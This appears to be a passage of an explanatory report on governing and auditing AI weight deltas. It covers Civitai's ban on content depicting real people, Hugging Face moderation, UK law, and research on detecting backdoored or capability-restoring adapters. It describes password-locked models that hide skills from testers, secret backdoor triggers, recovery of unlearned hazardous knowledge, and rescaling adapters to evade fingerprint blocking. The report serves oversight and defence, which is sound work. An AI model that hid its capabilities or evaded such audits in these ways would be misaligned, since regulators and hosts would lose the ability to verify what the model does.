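Payment companies played a large part in Civitai's ban on content depicting real people. The site had already tightened its adult-content rules in April under pressure from card processors, and in May it lost its card processing. It told users that removing content depicting real people was a condition of continuing talks with replacement payment firms. It also cited new American and European laws, but the timing suggests the threat to its income was decisive. Researchers and journalists had criticised the site for years without getting such a broad ban.

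Payment companies can therefore change a site's rules within days, much faster than a legislature, but they have little reason to write them carefully. A ban on depicting any real person is simple to apply, but it also removes satire, historical portraits and models that people made of themselves. There is also no particular reason to expect a card company to notice a virology adapter. Sexual content has long worried these firms because it can lead to disputed payments and damage their reputation, whereas a biology file on a free site might involve no payment at all.

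### Hugging Face's rules and removal

Hugging Face hosts a much wider range of models, so it needs rules that depend more on context. Its 2023 content policy prohibits unlawful material, malware, sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without the consent of the person shown. The policy covers models and datasets as well as text and pictures. Moderators consider where a model came from, how its author handles it and how people use it. This test is broader than the one in the British abuse-image offence because later use can count against a file whose author meant well.

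Anyone can report a repository, the page that holds a model's files. Staff may discuss the problem with the uploader and ask for changes, such as a warning or a clearer description. They can also restrict access to the repository or disable it. An uploader can also "gate" a model, so that people must identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading it.

The policy had no separate category for restored biological knowledge or cyberattack skills when Hugging Face introduced it. A moderator could remove an adapter that broke the law or contained malware, but would have to judge the likely use of a lawful adapter that made a model better at virology.

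British law will give hosting sites another reason to act on reports of abuse-image generators. Under section 72, a site that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and promptly removes the file or disables access once it finds out. The exemption does not require sites to search for such files. "Promptly" has no fixed meaning here, whereas the Act gives online services at most 48 hours to remove a real intimate image after the person shown makes a valid report.

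The exemption covers storage. A site that lets visitors run an adapter on its own machines does more than store it, and may be supplying a service that the offence covers. The Act also contains a separate offence for site operators who intend to facilitate child abuse, with a maximum sentence of ten years, but it had not come into force by late August either.

### Whether removed files come back

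Some banned models quickly reappear on other sites. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that had previously been on Civitai. Users had organised to save and re-upload the files after the ban. That is about a seventh of the number in the Oxford study, although the two counts used different methods and some files may have gone elsewhere.

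In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a language model, GPT-4chan, on posts from a 4chan message board known for racist abuse and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but a copy remained available from the Internet Archive.

Neither case shows that removal is useless. A large site offers a search engine, user reviews and reliable download links, and people who have to hunt for a copy elsewhere may give up. Nobody seems to have measured whether total downloads fell after Civitai's ban. Removal probably deters casual users more than it deters an organised community that values the files.

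Quick removal matters most for an adapter that restores a hazardous capability and is hard to remake. Taking it down before anyone else has a copy could prevent harm, but after 430 downloads the site would be relying on everyone who downloaded it not to share it.

### Applying a purpose test to biology and hacking

Tools for making abuse images are unusually easy to regulate by purpose because making the images is itself a crime. Such tools have no lawful customers outside policing and authorised testing. A false label does little to help a seller, since there is no legitimate version of the product to imitate.

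Most hazardous knowledge has research and defensive uses. A vaccine laboratory might train an adapter to restore viral knowledge to a filtered model, and a security company might train one to find flaws in its customers' networks. An attacker could want the same files. If a law copied the wording of the abuse-image offence, both organisations could cite a lawful purpose, but so could an attacker who described the adapter plausibly. If courts responded by interpreting "purpose" broadly, researchers would risk prosecution for owning ordinary research tools.

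Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 dealt with this difficulty by banning only biological agents of a type and quantity that has no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous agent for protective work. A delta is neither an agent nor a toxin, and it is hard to describe as equipment designed to use one for hostile purposes. Parliament would probably need a new provision to cover it.

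The hacking-tools offence already covers "any program or data held in electronic form", so it could apply to an adapter made for use in computer crime. Security professionals objected when Parliament created the offence, because the same program can test a network or attack one. Guidance for prosecutors therefore tells them to consider whether an article was developed solely for crime, is sold through legitimate channels and has substantial lawful use. Those questions are less helpful for an adapter posted yesterday by an unknown account than for an established commercial tool.

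A purpose test would work best for a specialised file, such as an adapter trained on methods for producing a weapon and advertised as restoring them. The reasonable-person test from the intimate-image offence would fit better than the wording on abuse-image generators, because it depends on how the maker presents and distributes the file as well as on what the maker claims to have intended. Such a law should cover making and supplying but not simple possession, and it would need a defence for legitimate research from the day it takes effect. It would still miss a general biology adapter that an honest scientist published without realising how much it could help an attacker, because only a test of what the file does could identify that danger.

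Hosting sites would have a similar problem. A moderator can often recognise an abuse-image tool from its description, but judging a virology adapter may take an expert, a laboratory result and a lot of time. An exemption that ends when the site "knows" would change little if nobody at the site can tell whether an adapter is hazardous. A government body that tests suspicious adapters could solve part of this by sending the site a notice about a particular file, which the uploader could challenge. The site would then only have to check whether it still hosted the file, and could block identical copies.

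## Ways to check what a weight delta does

Any rule on weight deltas works only if someone can find out what a given file does. The uploader writes the file's description, which may be false, and nobody can tell what the file does by reading its numbers. A checker has to run the changed model, analyse the weights with software, or trust a record of where the file came from.

### Testing before and after

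The simplest check is to test the base model, apply the delta and run the same tests again. Suppose an unlearned model answers 31% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly, and 62% with an adapter loaded. The adapter has restored the knowledge, regardless of how it is labeled. Without the first test, we couldn't tell whether the base model already scored 62%. An unlearning delta also needs a test with its sign reversed.

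The checker must know which base model a delta fits. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues at AISI, 2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform and found that the base model's family was identifiable for 98.1% of them. But a family contains many versions, and a dangerous delta can look useless when applied to the wrong one.

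Most hosting sites lack the experts and sensitive material needed to test well for hazardous capabilities. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a failed attempt to generate child abuse images is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States. It also cites a figure of hundreds of thousands of new adapters trained on Civitai in one month, far too many to test by hand.

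A model can pass the tests and still have a hazardous capability. The training set for *Introspection Adapters* (2026), a method for making models report what they have learned, includes 28 models that answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. A tester without the password would conclude that these models were bad at mathematics. Someone could hide knowledge of pathogens in the same way.

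A tester can sometimes detect hidden behaviour by comparing the next-word probabilities of the base and altered models, not just their finished answers. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a 270-million-weight model to have a backdoor, which made it write code that contacted the wrong internet address when the prompt contained a secret phrase. Bulut ran the base and altered models on six ordinary tasks, listed the words the alteration had made more likely, and had a language model review the list. The reviewer flagged 46 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of 48 backdoored adapters. Bulut did not test the check against an attacker who knew about it.

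### Proving that a change stayed within limits

A checker may not be allowed to see the weights. For example, a company might fine-tune a private model and want to show a regulator that it changed only what it had permission to change. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (April 2026), Shang and Chen proposed doing this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

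The company first computes a commitment to each model, a short code derived from its weights. The code hides the weights but prevents the company from swapping them later. The company then computes a proof that the two committed models differ only within agreed limits, and the regulator checks the proof against the commitments. An honest company always passes, and a dishonest one has a negligible chance of passing. The proof reveals nothing about the weights because a simulator without access to them could produce a convincing imitation. A company can't use the same method to cheat because the simulator needs freedoms the company lacks, such as choosing the random challenges in advance.

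Shang and Chen cover three kinds of limit, which a regulator can combine or vary between layers. A delta that restores a hazardous capability could satisfy any of them.

| Limit | What it restricts | A restoring delta that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The overall size of the change | The reverse of a gentle unlearning delta |
| Rank | The complexity of the change, as in LoRA | A small adapter trained on hazardous text |
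| Sparsity | The number of weights that change | The reverse of an RMU delta, if the limit allows changes to three layers |

The sparsity check is the easiest to follow. In the toy model from the first section, unlearning changed the weights by (−0.4, −0.1, 0.2). Suppose the company claims that it changed only the first weight, by −0.4. The regulator picks random multipliers, say (3, 5, 2), after the company has committed to its claim. The true change gives

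3 × (−0.4) + 5 × (−0.1) + 2 × 0.2 = −1.3

but the claimed change gives −1.2, so the proof fails. Multipliers of (3, 2, 1) would have missed the lie, because the two hidden changes would have cancelled out. The real system draws multipliers from an enormous range and repeats the test, which makes such luck negligible. It also does the sums on committed values, so the regulator never sees the weights.

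The complete proof for a language model with 7 billion weights took 8.2 minutes to produce on one high-end processor and 310 milliseconds to check. It was 3.8 megabytes, compared with more than a gigabyte for a general-purpose method. Shang and Chen also tested an image model and a small classifier, which took seconds or less. They describe models of 70 billion weights and above as an unsolved engineering challenge.

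The norm check seems weaker than they report. The company adds up the changes in a block of weights, giving each a random plus or minus sign, and proves that the total stays below a threshold. It does this many times. A change of norm N usually gives totals of around N, but the threshold is

τ = ε √(2 ln(2m/δ))

where ε is the permitted norm, m is the number of totals and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 2⁻³⁰, roughly the error rate they report, the threshold is more than 6.5 times the permitted norm. A change 10% over the limit would therefore nearly always pass, although Shang and Chen report that the check rejects larger changes than that almost every time.

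Nobody needs such a proof if both models are public.

### Small changes with large effects

Shang and Chen acknowledge that their proofs limit how far the weights move, not what the model does. A small weight change can affect behavior more than a large one. Suppose a model refuses a request when its refusal score is above zero, and for hazardous requests that score equals a single weight of 0.02. Lowering that weight by 0.03 makes the model answer hazardous requests, while adding 5 to a weight the model never uses has no effect.

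Small weight deltas can also have large effects in real models. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter with only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, for a model with about 7 billion weights. The adapter raised the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 76% to 91%. In a second experiment, a 13-number adapter raised the model's average on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the improvement from retraining all its weights.

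The 26-byte adapter is too small to store much new knowledge, so it probably drew out ability that the model already had. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. A minimum file size would therefore be a particularly poor filter for deltas that unlock existing capabilities.

Two changes of equal size can also have different effects. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained some adapters to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. After equal amounts of training, the two groups had the same size profile. But models with the harmful-preference adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 15.3% for the unhelpful-preference adapters and 11.2% for ordinary adapters. The study had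 only 38 adapters for one small model, but that is enough to show that the size of a change is not always a reliable guide to its effect.

### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

The direction of a change is more informative than its size. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activations of models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They fed both versions the same web text, unrelated to that subject, and averaged the differences over the first five tokens. When they translated these differences into words, those for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes yielded "Culinary".

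The researchers gave such clues to an AI agent and asked it what each model had been trained to do. Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights, the agent identified the broad purpose of 91%. An agent that could only chat with the models identified 39%, even with 50 questions. All 33 models had narrow training, so the test did not measure how often the agent would wrongly suspect an ordinary model. The traces were faint or absent after broad chat training, and they faded when the training data included enough unrelated text.

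*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that starts from the weight delta but still requires running the model. The method uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to split the change in each matrix into simple parts and rank them by strength. The strongest parts tend to correspond to newly trained behaviour. The software records how strongly ordinary conversations activate each part, then flags any conversation outside the normal range.

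| Altered models | Relevant conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, five types | 66.67% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Full fine-tunes with backdoors, three types | 93.33% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Backdoors added through reinforcement learning | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Harry Potter knowledge unlearned | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr after RMU | 36.21% | 0.74% |
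| Model with circuit breaking | 95.42% | 0.90% |

For the backdoors, a relevant conversation is one that contains the secret trigger. For the last three rows, it is one about material the developer tried to remove or block. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.67% to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary chats. They got a much better result with different words.

These are good results for monitoring a model in use, but a hosting site needs to judge a file before anyone uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried auditing models by looking for unusual conversations in a large sample. The audits found unlearned subjects and some quirks of popular models, such as Qwen's tendency to use emoji, but this method cannot find a backdoor that no conversation in the sample triggers.

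The same analysis can reveal what a developer tried to remove. Zhong and Raghunathan used it to restore part of the hazardous knowledge that RMU had suppressed in Zephyr. Decisions about publishing unlearning deltas may therefore need to cover the tools for checking them. The risk would be greatest if a tool worked without the original weights, because people could then use it on an unlearned model whose original is secret. Zhong and Raghunathan tried a version that needs no base model, and its success at detecting backdoors varied from near chance to perfect.

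Other researchers want the model to describe the change in plain language. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions such as what topic it was trained on. This would suit a moderator with no technical background. But *WaXup* (2026), which improves the training of such tools, acknowledges that the tools would need to work on as wide a range of models as possible to audit unknown ones.

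### Screening whole repositories

A hosting site would ideally scan each upload automatically without running it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) reduced each adapter to 20 statistics and trained a simple classifier for each of three small language models. Each classifier correctly sorted all 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in its test. With only 50 clean adapters, though, a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 6% of clean adapters could still produce no false alarms by luck. The test also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

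In Bulut's experiment, checking weights alone worked much worse for adapters than for full fine-tunes. A script summarised each weight change on one page, and a language model compared the page with a description of what the change was supposed to do. This caught 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes but none of the 48 backdoored adapters. It wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean full fine-tunes (2.2%).

That false-alarm rate would be a problem on a large site. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are harmful and the same rates apply. The scan would find about 85 of the harmful files and wrongly flag about 2,200 others, so reviewers would examine about 26 harmless files for each harmful one. The site could still use the scan to choose which files to test properly, but automatically removing flagged files would be unfair to most of the people affected.

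Comparing a file with its description also misses hazards that the description discloses. When Bulut's description permitted the redirect, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 models. An adapter accurately labelled as restoring virology knowledge would pass such a check, so a hazard screen has to test for particular capabilities as well as for mismatches with the description.

Africa and colleagues built a screen of this kind for image adapters. They used the age of the people in harmless training pictures as a stand-in for abuse material, and extracted the main direction of each adapter's weight change. Their classifier distinguished adapters trained on children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did not confidently misclassify any of 627 unrelated adapters. When a secret trigger hid the subject, the score fell to 0.83. Compressing the adapter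 to 4 bits made almost no difference.

This is encouraging for sites that cannot legally generate the images, but each base model needs its own detector, and the study did not test adapters for actual abuse images. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested such adapters, which they obtained through authorised organisations. They fed random noise through the model and examined its activations without producing a picture, and they report that this reliably identified harmful adapters. Both teams judged files individually, but files that look harmless alone may act differently in combination.

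Detectors can also fail on adapters made by unfamiliar methods. Paul's classifier perfectly separated ordinary adapters from those trained to produce harmful or unhelpful answers, but it rated every adapter made by a different technique as healthier than all of the harmful and unhelpful ones. The adapters made by that technique caused the model to produce gibberish, so they were more broken than dangerous, but a useful screen should not rate them as healthy.

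Publishing a detector lets uploaders test their files against it first. Africa and colleagues withheld two evasion methods that worked moderately well against theirs.

### Provenance records and signatures

A provenance record states a file's base model and training data, who made it and how. Most adapters have poor records. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, 21% of adapters came with detailed information about training, while another 45% listed little more than the base model, the length of training and a trigger word. Uploaders control this information and can change it.

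A digital signature would make a record harder to forge. The maker uses a secret key to compute a code from the file and its record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that neither has changed since. For a delta, the signed record should include a fingerprint of the exact base model, because the delta's effect depends on the model it is applied to. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file, but it doesn't show what the file does. An anonymous uploader can create a new key in seconds, and a respected laboratory can sign a hazardous adapter by mistake.

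Signed test results would be more useful. A government body could test adapters for hosting sites and sign a statement of the scores, which sites could rely on without seeing the test questions. The statement would apply only to the adapter and base model tested together, and to the tests that were run.

File fingerprints are easy to defeat, accidentally or deliberately. Doubling every number in one of a LoRA adapter's two matrices and halving every number in the other leaves its effect the same but changes the file's fingerprint, so a site that blocked only identical copies would miss it. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts each adapter to a standard form that is the same for all equivalent versions. Its purpose is to predict what adapters do, but a site could also use the standard form to recognise a banned file that someone had rescaled.

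Shang and Chen suggest chaining their proofs, one for each round of fine-tuning. If one proof fails, a checker can reject every later version. However, the limits need to cover the whole chain because permitted changes add up. Ten rounds that each allow a change of rank 8 could together produce a change of rank 80.

Records of training data may also become less informative. *WaXup* points out that language models are becoming able to edit weights directly, which could change a model's behaviour without any training data to inspect.
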